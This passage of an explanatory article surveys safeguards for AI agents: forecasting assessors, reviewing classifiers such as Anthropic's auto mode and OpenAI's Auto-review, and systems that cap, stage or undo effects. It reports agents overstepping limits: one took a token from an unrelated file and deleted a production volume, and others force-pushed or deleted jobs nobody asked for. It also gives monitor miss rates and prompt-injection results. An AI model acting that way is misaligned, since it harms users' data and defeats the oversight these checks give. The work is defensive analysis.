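*Sim(S, s)* measures how closely the predicted summary *S* matches *s*, a summary of what actually happened. The other term, *u*, measures the quality of the safety judgements that Vanguard bases on *S*. Equal weights worked best. When Xiong and colleagues rewarded only similarity, the guarded agent completed 35 per cent of the harmless tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tool use, compared with 68 per cent under equal weights. A summary can describe most of what happens accurately and still omit what matters for safety.

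With Vanguard, attacks or other unsafe behaviour succeeded in an average of 7.1 per cent of runs across four benchmarks, compared with 23.0 per cent for six other safeguards and 39.7 per cent with none. The agent completed as many harmless AgentDojo tasks with Vanguard as it did without a guard.

All these systems use a separate assessor. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (Hahm, Jin and colleagues, 2025), the agent makes the forecast itself. It first draws a diagram of its task, with nodes for outside conditions, its own choices and its goals, and arrows from causes to effects. A program checks the diagram for faults such as circular causes. The agent then consults the diagram before each action and updates it as it learns more.

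In 4,050 tests that gave agents harmful code or asked them for it, GPT-4o caused the intended damage in 41.8 per cent of cases with the diagram, 54.2 per cent with an ordinary safety prompt and 69.9 per cent with neither. On phones, some agents completed up to 14 per cent fewer low-risk tasks, mainly because they stopped to ask for consent before reading text messages.

The diagram puts the agent's assumptions in writing, where someone can check them. But the agent at PocketOS would probably have drawn a staging volume, and then reasoned correctly from a diagram that didn't match the real system.

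### Forecasts as numbers

A written forecast takes seconds because a language model produces it word by word. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this delay by representing the session as a fixed-size list of numbers and predicting how a proposed action would change the list. It then calculates an immediate-hazard score and a prefix-risk score, which rises as the session drifts towards harm. An assessment takes 25 milliseconds on average. However, a reviewer gets only the scores, with no description of what would go wrong.

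To learn the prefix-risk score, DreamGuard trains on past sessions in which people have marked the first harmful step, *t*<sub>haz</sub>. Each step *t* shortly before it gets the target

$$y_t = \exp\!\left(-\frac{t_{\text{haz}} - t - 1}{\rho}\right)$$

If ρ is 2, the target is 1 for the step just before the harm, 0.61 for the step before that, and 0.37 one step earlier. DreamGuard therefore learns to give early signs lower scores, and it averages the scores over several steps so that one odd action does not trigger an alarm.

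Lin and colleagues set the alarm threshold using sessions known to be safe. With 99 such sessions and a target of 5 per cent false alarms, they would record each session's highest score and use the 95th lowest of these as the threshold. This works if new sessions resemble the old ones. On SafetyDrift, the benchmark that supplied the training sessions, DreamGuard caught 96.3 per cent of the unsafe sessions in a held-out test and flagged 3.7 per cent of the safe ones. With the same thresholds on three other benchmarks, it caught between 74 and 77 per cent of the unsafe sessions and flagged 9.8, 13.6 and 29.4 per cent of the safe ones. A company would therefore need to recalibrate the thresholds on its own records.

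Lin and colleagues also ran SafePred on the four benchmarks. It detected between 15 and 38 per cent of the unsafe sessions and took 7 to 19 seconds per assessment. SafePred may have done worse because Lin and colleagues had a competing system to promote and because Chen and colleagues had designed it for agents that work through a screen. But the result is so far below the near-perfect safety in Chen and colleagues' tests that a company should try SafePred on its own operations before relying on it.

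Another option is to calculate the probability that a session will end badly. Lin and colleagues describe ProbGuard, a 2025 system that does this using a set of safety states that people define in advance. The idea behind such a calculation is easiest to see in a small invented example. At each step, an agent either stays in its present state or moves to another with a fixed probability:

| Present state | Stays | Finds a powerful token | Deletes production data | Finishes safely |
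| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Working normally | 90% | 2% | 0% | 8% |
| Holding a powerful token | 70% | – | 10% | 20% |

Let *h(x)* be the probability of eventually deleting production data from state *x*. It is 1 once the data is gone and 0 once the agent has finished safely. For the other states,

$$h(x) = \sum_y P(x, y)\, h(y)$$

where *P(x, y)* is the probability of moving from *x* to *y*. An agent that holds the token will eventually either delete the data or finish safely, and the odds are 10 to 20, so *h* is 33 per cent. An agent working normally has a 20 per cent chance of finding the token before it finishes, so its *h* is 6.7 per cent. A gate set at 20 per cent would stop the agent as soon as it picked up the token, before it proposed any deletion.

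The calculation is exact and fast, and anyone can check it. But like the expected-harm formula, it leaves out any state that nobody has listed, and the 10 per cent has to come from past sessions, which rarely include such a deletion.

### How much the forecast adds

Besides forecasting, predictive assessors include safety policies, extra training or advice to the agent, and these could reduce harm without a forecast. Four of the research groups repeated a test with part of the forecasting removed. The table includes AgentHarm, a set of harmful requests and matching harmless ones, and ASSE-Security, a set of recorded sessions.

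| Research group | Part removed | Measure | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | Long-term prediction | Safe tasks among those with long-term risks | 44 of 44 | 41 of 44 |
| Wang and colleagues | Training to predict states and unsafe steps | Harm score on AgentHarm | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Xiong and colleagues | Training to forecast | Unsafe runs, average of three benchmarks | 7.2% | 14.9% |
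| Lin and colleagues | Prediction of the next state | False alarms on ASSE-Security | 9.8% | 25.4% |

Forecasting helped in all four cases, although each group was testing its own design. The result for Vanguard is the most informative because Xiong and colleagues also gave it a true summary of what happened next. This reduced unsafe runs only from 7.2 to 5.2 per cent, so most of the failures that remained after forecasting were not due to poor forecasts.

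A model that predicts better can be worse at recognising danger. Yu and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3-VL that other researchers had trained only to predict phone screens. It scored 71.4 per cent on prediction, compared with 70.2 per cent for the original model, but caught 51.0 per cent of unsafe sessions, compared with 63.7 per cent for the original. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) likewise reports that giving predictions a larger role does not steadily improve safety.

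### Errors over several steps

To look further ahead, a world model can predict the state after the proposed action, then the agent's next action, then the state after that, and so on. Researchers call this a *rollout*. Its *horizon* is the number of steps it covers.

Each prediction in a rollout starts from the previous one, so an early mistake affects all the later predictions. Suppose an agent proposes to back up a database and then delete it. If the world model wrongly predicts that the backup will succeed, it will also predict that someone can undo the deletion. The second prediction follows sensibly from the first, and the assessor passes a plan that would destroy the data.

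If each prediction is right with probability *p* and errors are independent, the chance that *n* predictions in a row are right is *p<sup>n</sup>*. At 95 per cent accuracy, a ten-step rollout is entirely right 60 per cent of the time. SeerGuard achieved 76.2 per cent on single questions about the next screen, and at that accuracy five steps would all be right 26 per cent of the time. These figures are rough, because some errors make no difference to safety and one error often causes others.

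Even a perfect model of the computer could not predict everything that other people will do to it. An attacker may have planted instructions on a page that the agent has not opened yet, or a colleague may change a setting during the task. A rollout could branch to cover such events, but with five possibilities at each step, six steps would produce 15,625 futures.

Chen and colleagues avoid rollouts in SafePred for these reasons. The world model predicts one step in detail and judges the longer term only in general terms, directly from the current state, so it never uses a predicted screen as the input to another prediction. For the Python change, it only has to detect that other programs depend on the old version, not predict which one will fail first. However, the long-term judgement gives a reviewer less to check than a sequence of steps would, and it can still be wrong about events that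 the current state does not reveal.

Xiong and colleagues measured how much harder early forecasts are by giving Vanguard only the first part of each session. Across three benchmarks, an average of 28.0 per cent of runs were unsafe when it was given the first quarter, 17.5 per cent when it was given the first half, and 7.2 per cent when it was given the whole session. The difference was greatest on LPS-Bench, a test of long plans on a computer, where the figures were 49.8, 27.9 and 7.5 per cent.

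An assessor can reduce these errors by forecasting again before each step, using the actual state instead of the predicted one. This works well when harm builds up over several reversible operations. At PocketOS, a single request deleted the volume, so a forecast would have been useful only before that request, while the agent was still working on the assumption that it was in staging.

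## Risk review by a second model

At PocketOS, a reviewer could have stopped the deletion without predicting what it would do. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the agent had taken its token from a file unrelated to the task. Either fact was a good reason to refuse the request, even if the reviewer didn't know which environment the volume belonged to.

A second language model can review a proposed action, using part of the session and a written policy to decide whether the action may run. Its answer can be as short as one word, and it does not have to write a forecast first, so it is fast enough to check every consequential action.

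The model can also use context that a fixed rule misses. A rule that matches the text of a command treats every "git push", which uploads code, the same way, even though the upload is routine if it goes to the team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one.

People understand such differences, but they tire of answering prompts, whereas a reviewing model applies the same policy however many requests it reviews. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), users of the coding agent Claude Code accepted 93 per cent of its permission prompts, and over time many stopped paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule to avoid the prompts. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which in practice means almost any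 action.

### How auto mode works

In auto mode, a model called the classifier reviews Claude Code's actions in place of the user. Anthropic introduced the mode in March 2026, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the built-in starting mode for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. The original design sorts actions into three tiers:

| Tier | Actions | Check before running |
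| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reading and searching files, and actions that the user has allowed with a narrow rule | None |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project | None, because the user can review the edits through version control |
| 3 | Everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project | Classifier |

Rules that allow almost any program to run do not apply in auto mode, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

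The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a yes-or-no answer without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it allows the action, the action runs. If it flags the action, the second stage reasons through the same material before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so only a small share need the slower reasoning.

The policy has more than twenty rules on what to block, such as irreversible deletions, searches for usable credentials and changes that weaken security. It also has instructions for reading the user's intent and a short list of exceptions. The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode would block this because the job might belong to someone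 else.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. An agent that has mistaken production for staging therefore can't pass the mistake on by describing a harmless deletion. Instructions an attacker plants in a web page can't reach the classifier either. But the classifier also can't tell whether the agent looked up an identifier or made it up.

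When Anthropic added the explanations and outputs, the classifier became worse at recognising overeager actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. Removing the user's messages gave the fewest misses, but the classifier then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to the user, or ends the session if no user is present. The classifier also checks any task the agent delegates to a helper, because the agent's instructions would look like a user's in the helper's session.

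The main practical benefit is fewer interruptions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default.

### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first contained 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The second contained 52 overeager actions from real sessions, which an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to an outside party.

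| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only release actions that the first stage flagged, so it reduces false alarms and adds misses.

All these figures come from Anthropic, which sells the product, although it is candid about the 17 per cent, calling it "the honest number". The small sample is a larger problem. The 17 per cent represents nine missed actions out of 52, and if the cases were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate would run from about 8 to 30 per cent. The sample also excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed, and a classifier may be more likely to miss those too.

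### How many blocks are justified

A false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent sounds negligible, but harmless actions vastly outnumber harmful ones. Let *π* be the share of actions that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful actions that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions that it blocks. The share of blocks that are justified is

$$\frac{\pi c}{\pi c + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose 100 of 100,000 actions are harmful. At auto mode's published rates, the classifier catches about 83 of them and misses 17. It also blocks 0.4 per cent of the 99,900 harmless actions, which is about 400. Of the 483 blocks, 83 are justified, or about one in six. The share depends heavily on how common harmful actions are:

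| Harmful actions per 100,000 | Caught | Missed | Harmless actions blocked | Justified blocks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 400 | 1 in 49 |
| 100 | 83 | 17 | 400 | 1 in 6 |
| 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 396 | 2 in 3 |

This calculation combines rates from two datasets. The false-alarm rate comes from ordinary work at Anthropic, and the miss rate comes from a small collection of overeager actions. Both rates could differ at a company with other tasks, users and policies, so the one-in-six figure is only an illustration for that company until it has measured its own rates.

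One justified block in six is tolerable if the agent only has to retry after a false alarm, but much less so if a person has to investigate every block, because five out of six investigations would find nothing wrong.

If a company's agents propose 1,000 operations a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, the same rates imply four false alarms a day, one justified block every 12 days and one miss about every two months. Given the confidence interval above, the time between misses could be one to four months. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much damage a miss causes, which could range from losing a test file to losing a customer database.

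By the same arithmetic, with 100 harmful actions in 100,000, the first stage alone would block about 8,500 harmless actions and miss seven harmful ones. Adding the second stage avoids roughly 8,100 of those false alarms but misses ten more harmful actions, which is worthwhile only if a miss does less harm than about 780 false alarms. That is probably true of most coding mistakes, but almost certainly not of deleting a production database. A company could therefore let the first stage's decision stand for actions that might destroy important data.

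*Balanced agreement*, like the F1 score, hides this trade-off. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), a study of AI models that review code patches, defines it as the average of the share of wrong patches the reviewer rejects and the share of correct ones it accepts. On the equivalent measure, auto mode's first stage alone scores 92.5 per cent and the full system 91.3 per cent, although the first stage raises 21 times as many false alarms.

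The study also calculates what share of accepted patches would be correct if 16.7 per cent of incoming patches were wrong. This measure accounts for the base rate, but it changes little when harmful actions are rare. If one action in a thousand is harmful, 99.9 per cent of actions are harmless without a reviewer, and auto mode raises the harmless share of accepted actions only to 99.98 per cent. Reporting the numbers of misses and false alarms separately is more useful for authorisation.

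### Later tests of auto mode

Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into real coding sessions. After the first round, Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its environment, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The classifier also improved on the unseen attacks, where the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2 per cent of those the old version had caught.

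The classifier also blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in an experiment comparing it with human testers, and this rate did not fall in longer sessions.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 2.4 per cent of the auto mode sessions and 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging but may not be due to the classifier, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

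None of these tests repeats the one on real overeager actions, so none replaces its 17 per cent figure. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81 per cent on deliberately ambiguous requests. They attribute this to a very different workload and do not think it contradicts Anthropic's figure.

### How Auto-review works

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can read files, edit chosen folders and run local commands, but cannot use the network. It has to request approval for anything else. With Auto-review, a second Codex agent, rather than the user, decides whether to approve the request.

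OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the requests that go to the reviewer, including commands that need wider permissions, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites. Calls to outside tools can also require review, depending on the tools' labels or the user's settings. Actions that the sandbox already allows do not go to the reviewer. The reviewer therefore handles far fewer actions than auto mode's classifier, but its coverage depends on where the company sets the sandbox's limits.

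The reviewer considers how much harm the action could do and whether the user authorised it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the reviewer can approve a low-risk action automatically, but can approve a high-risk one only if the user has authorised it clearly enough. For example, the reviewer might approve deleting a folder of customer records if the user asked to delete that specific folder, but not if the agent decided that it needed the space.

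Unlike auto mode's classifier, the reviewer sees the agent's visible messages and relevant tool output. It can also look up missing facts with read-only commands, though it rarely does. If an earlier command had listed a volume as production, the reviewer could use that fact, whereas auto mode's original design would withhold it from the classifier. The reviewer is also more exposed to the agent's own account of events. Anthropic found that such material made its classifier worse, but this may not apply to a different model with a different policy.

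If the reviewer refuses a request, the agent receives the reason and must find a substantially safer method or ask the user. It may not pursue the same result indirectly. Three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews, stop the agent's current turn. A user who disagrees with a refusal can approve that exact action for one retry, but the retry goes through review again. Under some policies, the user cannot override a refusal.

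### Auto-review's figures

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates OpenAI's internal use with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer method after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

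| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Requests to leave the sandbox that the reviewer approved | 99.1% |
| All actions that ran without a refusal | 99.93% |
| Artificial overeager actions that the reviewer refused | 90.3% |
| Artificial prompt-injection attacks that the reviewer refused | 99.3% |

*Prompt injection* means planting instructions in material that an agent will read. The last figure covers three kinds of attack. Across all kinds, the reviewer refused 90.2 per cent of attacks, and Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the rest were not serious enough to refuse.

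The approval rate shows how rarely Auto-review blocks requests, but not how often its decisions are correct. Trębacz and colleagues measured the rate on requests that users had already approved. If users were right to approve all of them, the false-alarm rate would be 0.9 per cent. But users approve nearly everything, so some of Auto-review's refusals may have been justified.

Auto-review's 90.3 per cent and auto mode's 83 per cent also do not show that Auto-review is better, because OpenAI used artificial cases, Anthropic used real ones, and each company wrote its own definition of overeager behaviour. Both companies reported their own results.

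Trajectory Labs tested both products on the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each. According to Anthropic, which commissioned the test, none of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83 per cent succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without a reviewer, the rates were 0.09 per cent for the Claude models and 19.03 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the difference between the products therefore came from the agents. Auto-review prevented more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, while auto mode had almost none to prevent. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

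### Using a risk score to decide how much review a change needs

Auto mode reviews an action more thoroughly if the first stage flags it. Meta applies the same principle to changes in its source code, using a numerical risk score and several depths of review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, called RADAR. Meta built it because AI agents had greatly increased the number of changes, and the share that people reviewed within a day was falling.

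A machine-learning model first estimates how likely each change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, and ranks it against other changes. A threshold of P20 means that only the 20 per cent of changes with the lowest risk qualify for automatic review. The threshold and the depth of review depend on where the change came from:

| Source of the change | Usual threshold | Review |
| --- | --- | --- |
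| A program that follows fixed rules | None | Engineers approve the program once, and its individual changes need no AI review |
| An AI agent doing a type of task with a good safety record | P50 | Fixed checks, then a language model |
| Other AI agents | P20 | Fixed checks, then a language model |
| A person | P5 | Fixed checks and a language model, then a person after release unless the change meets stricter criteria |

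The language model reads the code and classifies each edit using a list of safe and risky types. It approves the change only if every edit is of a safe type and its confidence is at least eight out of ten. If it finds any sign of risk, it sends the change to a person. Changes that AI agents wrote also wait for a set time after approval, during which a person can still reject them.

A type of task counts as having a good safety record if it has caused no production incidents in the past 60 days and has had few reversals or rejections. But even if 300 changes have caused no incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, by the usual 95 per cent bound of 3/*n*. Meta allows some types of task up to 2,000 automatic changes a day, which could cause 20 incidents a day at a 1 per cent rate. Meta can pause a type of task after an incident, so the system relies on early incidents being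 small enough to learn from.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720 of them. Engineers later reversed the changes it reviewed at a third of the rate for other changes, and those changes caused production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so a low incident rate is expected whether or not the review adds anything. If a risk score divided all changes into two halves, and the safer half caused 2 per cent of the incidents, its incident rate would be 1/49 of the other half's even if nobody reviewed it. The figures suggest that Meta can identify low-risk changes, but they can't show how many mistakes the language model catches.

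Domain experts also examined the incidents and apparently concluded that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. If so, that is better evidence that Meta lost little by skipping human review, although it rests on Meta's own judgement in hindsight.

Meta also relaxed one threshold from P25 to P50, and Adams and colleagues report no loss of safety. However, they give incident and reversal rates only for the whole period, not separately for before and after the change, so readers cannot check this claim.

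A company could assign its agents' operations to levels of review in the same way, but the score would also need to account for severity, because Meta's model estimates only how likely an incident is. Meta can reverse a bad code change and releases new code in stages, which limits the damage from an error. An operation with a tiny chance of deleting the only copy of a database would get a low score from such a model, even though it needs the most careful review.

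### Permission and consequences

An operation's effects do not determine whether someone has permitted it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether safeguards account for this by placing the same operation in different authorisation contexts. Its main test has 40 scenarios with four contexts each. An assessor that only predicted effects would give the same answer in all four, although the operation may be permitted in one and forbidden in another.

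Permission also depends on a policy that someone has to choose. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counted 421 unauthorised changes by AI agents under a strict policy. Of those same changes, 170 would count as unauthorised under a policy that covers only changes visible to outsiders.

When Anthropic examined auto mode's misses, it found that in most cases the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed code changes. If the agent then force-pushes, it overwrites the history of the code on the server, which the user did not agree to. A better forecast would not prevent this mistake, because the classifier has already identified what the command does. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed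 the benefits.

A reviewer can also approve a harmful operation. If an engineer mistakes a production volume for a staging one and tells an agent to delete it, the instruction names the exact operation, so a reviewer that reads only the conversation has good reason to approve it. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledged that the classifier might allow risky actions if it lacked context about the environment or if the user's intent was ambiguous.

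Anthropic has since supplied some of that context. The classifier now receives a list of files with uncommitted changes before a command that could discard unsaved work, and the destination's status (public, private or trusted) before an upload of code. These are quick lookups, like the one that could have shown which environment the PocketOS volume belonged to, but someone has to build each one for each kind of system. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

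## Limiting and undoing effects instead of forecasting them

An engineer can build a lookup only for a danger that somebody has already thought of. Sceptics of forecasting see this as a general problem, because forecasts tend to be least reliable where they are most needed. A well-documented system with a complete dependency graph seldom surprises anyone, but when a system is poorly documented, like the car rental firm's with its unrecorded nightly export, the assessor and the engineers are missing the same facts. The sceptics would therefore put the effort into limiting how much harm any operation can do and making mistakes easy to reverse, since both help even if nobody foresaw the mistake.

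In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument for language-model agents. Checking a generated command before it runs requires understanding code, which is hard. Checking the result afterwards is often much easier, but it is safe only if the user can undo a bad result or has limited in advance how much harm it can do. GoEX, their open-source program for running agents' actions, therefore offers an undo function and what they call "damage confinement".

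### Bounding the worst case

GoEX confines damage mostly by restricting credentials. It stores the user's keys and releases only those for the service named in the request, so an agent asked to send a Slack message gets no access to the user's bank. This fails if the agent can find a key elsewhere, as the agent at PocketOS did.

A cap limits the amount of harm rather than the kind. Suppose an agent at the car rental firm issues refunds through a payment gateway. The gateway rejects any refund that is above $300 or would bring the total for the past 24 hours above $3,000. One day a faulty instruction makes the agent try to refund 3,875 bookings at $300 each, which would cost the firm $1,162,500. The gateway blocks further refunds after the tenth, when the total reaches $3,000. If nobody notices for three days, the firm loses at most $9,000.

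Nobody had to predict the faulty instruction. In terms of the expected-harm formula, the gateway ensures that a day's refunds lose no more than *C* = $3,000 in any state *s*, so

$$H(o) = \sum_{s} P(s)\, L(o, s) \le C \sum_{s} P(s) = C$$

whatever the probabilities are. The bound also covers states that nobody listed.

The cap delays some refunds on busy days. If a storm leads 40 customers to cancel bookings worth $250 each, the gateway refunds 12 of them and the other 28 wait for a person to handle theirs. The cap also applies only to what the gateway counts. If five agents each have a separate $3,000 allowance, the firm can lose $15,000 a day.

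Caps work best when harm grows with quantity. A limit of 50 deleted rows would have stopped the deletion of 1,240 customers. The limit should also count the bookings that the cascade deletes. It would still allow the deletion of a single row that holds the payment settings. At PocketOS, the agent deleted only one volume, so a cap on the number of deletions would not have helped.

A gradual rollout limits the harm from changes that affect many machines or users. The system applies the change to, for example, 1 per cent of them, compares these with the rest, and continues only if they show no problems. The first stage would catch a change that breaks bookings immediately, but one with delayed effects, such as cancelling a certificate renewal, would pass every stage. A gradual rollout also can't be used for an operation on a single target, such as deleting a company's only production volume.

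For deletions, a delay is more useful. The system makes the data inaccessible but erases it only after a set period, like the 48 hours that Railway gave dashboard users. The delay must be longer than the time it takes someone to notice the deletion. A 48-hour delay that starts on a Friday evening ends on Sunday evening, before most office staff are back. The agent also must not have permission to erase the data early. Even then, customers lose access until someone restores the data.

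### Undo and compensating actions

GoEX can undo a database change in two ways. It can keep the transaction open until the user accepts the result, which guarantees that the change can be rolled back but may make other users wait. Or it can have a language model write an undo command along with the original command. The change then takes effect immediately, without making others wait, but the undo command may be wrong.

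GoEX tests the pair of commands in a container, on a small database that the model also writes. This will catch many errors, but if the model has misunderstood the real database, its test database may reflect the same misunderstanding. For calls to outside services, GoEX records whether each undo worked and uses the record next time. Patil and colleagues describe this as allowing the model "to be wrong at most once", but even one mistake is too many if it deletes production data.

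Some changes can't be fully reversed, but a further action can make up for them. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) traces such *compensating actions* to sagas, a database technique that splits a long transaction into short ones and pairs each with an operation that undoes its effects. If an agent books a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. The hotel may keep a fee, which would leave the customer slightly worse off than before.

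Undoing an operation requires choosing the right compensating action and filling in its details. An earlier system, SagaLLM, leaves both to a language model. *Robust Agent Compensation* criticises this approach because the model may invent the action or its details. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that when several agents work at once, undoing one agent's work may require coordination with the others. For example, if a second agent has already added a passenger to a flight booking, cancelling the booking affects that passenger too.

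An agent also needs to know whether its original action took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where a service carried out a change but its confirmation was lost. Two small open-weight models completed 83.5 per cent of the workflows when nothing went wrong, but recovered from a lost confirmation only 46.7 per cent of the time in the same workflows. With a method that simply retried, 53.3 per cent of trials repeated an effect, such as charging a customer twice.

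Only three of the 12 workflows used services that supported idempotency keys, which are labels that let a service recognise a repeated request. In those three, the keys let the models recover every time without creating duplicates. The company that runs the agent can't add this protection alone. Retrying can also cause harm later, because the first attempt may still overwrite newer data after the retry has succeeded (Li, 2026, *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools*).

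### Cordon

Undoing an effect is unnecessary if it never leaves the agent's workspace. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, built a system that treats an agent's whole task as one transaction. It intercepts each tool call after the agent has chosen the tool and its inputs, but before anything outside the transaction changes. In their main example, an agent investigates an outage:

| The agent's step | What Cordon does |
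| --- | --- |
| Reads logs that contain an API key | Runs the read and records that the result contains a secret |
| Summarises the failures with a shell command | Runs the command in a copy of the workspace, and records that the summary came from the logs |
| Writes a note on how to fix the fault | Stores the note in the *shadow state*, a private version of the files |
| Sends a Slack message to the team | Holds the message in an *outbox* and records that it used the summary |

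Later steps read from the shadow state, so the agent can build on its own changes while the real files stay unchanged. When information passes from the logs into a summary and then into a message, each step looks reasonable by itself. Only the recorded path through all three reveals a possible leak, and that path remains even if the summary rewords the secret in a way that a text filter would miss.

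At the end of the task, Cordon checks the composed result. It commits a transaction *T* only under three conditions:

$$\text{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \text{valid}(T, C_t) \land \text{staged}(E) \land \text{recoverable}(W, D)$$

The first condition is that the task complies with *C<sub>t</sub>*, which combines the user's current intent, the authority given to the agent, and the company's policy. The second is that the outside effects *E* are still in the outbox. The third is that Cordon can still reverse the file changes *W* and deletions *D*.

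If all three hold, Cordon copies the approved changes to the real workspace and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages, or asks a person about a specific action. It also keeps a recovery log, and after a crash it doesn't resend a message unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows, which combined nine types of existing defence with five types of risk. Without protection, the agent caused the harmful effect in all 45. The researchers' own versions of the existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five after the harmful effect had occurred. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect.

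In one case, a routine-looking helper command would have added data to a sensitive login configuration file. Cordon ran the command, found the change in the shadow state and blocked it. In another, a cleanup command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed. This cap applies regardless of what the files are for.

The comparison with existing defences, 45 against 14, is less informative than it looks. Chen and colleagues designed the workflows around risks visible to Cordon, and they apparently tested each existing defence on only the five workflows in its own category. Companies often combine such defences, but the comparison did not test combinations. A workflow can also count as stopped when a person is asked to approve it, and that person may then let it proceed. In a test where every request was approved, there were 45 approvals in 45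 workflows, and the mean task time rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

On harmless tasks from part of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, agents scored 90.0 per cent with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it. On part of Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, they scored 100 per cent both with and without it. Staging the effects therefore doesn't seem to prevent agents from doing ordinary work.

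The rollback results are the most convincing because they depend less on the choice of risks. Cordon discarded a failed step in a median of 4.17 milliseconds and left nothing behind, and the task could continue in all 15 trials. Git's restore and reset commands left a median of 73 differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. Adding Git's clean command fixed 12 of the 15 trials, but Git did not restore changed file permissions.

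Chen and colleagues state that these guarantees cover only operations that pass through Cordon and whose effects it can observe. When an unsupported plug-in could change something through a channel that Cordon does not control, Cordon blocks the operation or records that it crossed the boundary, with no guarantee that it can reverse the operation. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can only keep a record and support attempts at compensation.

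At PocketOS, Cordon would probably have stopped the request if the agent had sent it from a shell command, because commands have no network access by default. If the agent had used an approved Railway tool, the request would have waited in the outbox. Whoever checked it would still have needed to know that the volume belonged to production.

### Effects with no undo

Patil and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that sending an email "isn't really reversible". The sender may be able to delete a message from a shared channel, but people who have read it will still remember it. Disclosed data is even harder to take back, because a recipient can copy it. A company can ask for a payment back, but the recipient may refuse or have spent the money. Caps help with payments, but a cap of one email offers little protection if that email contains a password.

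The practical answer is to hold irreversible actions back until the rest of the task is settled. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) lets reversible actions run immediately, so an agent booking a hotel gets a real confirmation, but holds emails and transfers at a gate. In a test, the gate blocked all 500 invalid emails and released all 500 valid ones. In a shop benchmark where 30 per cent of tool calls were made to fail, Atomix completed 57 per cent of tasks cleanly. Six other methods completed 0 to 7 per cent, and another, which restored checkpoints and replayed the work, completed 53 per cent.

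These results depend on someone having classified each action correctly. If an engineer mistakenly marks a transfer as reversible, it goes out immediately. Even when a booking is classified correctly, the hotel can see it before Atomix cancels it and may already have turned another guest away. Deciding what is reversible therefore also requires assessing impact, since someone has to know who will see the change and what they will do.

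The same applies to backups, as PocketOS found. A backup makes a deletion reversible only if the deletion can't also erase the backup, and someone has to test that.

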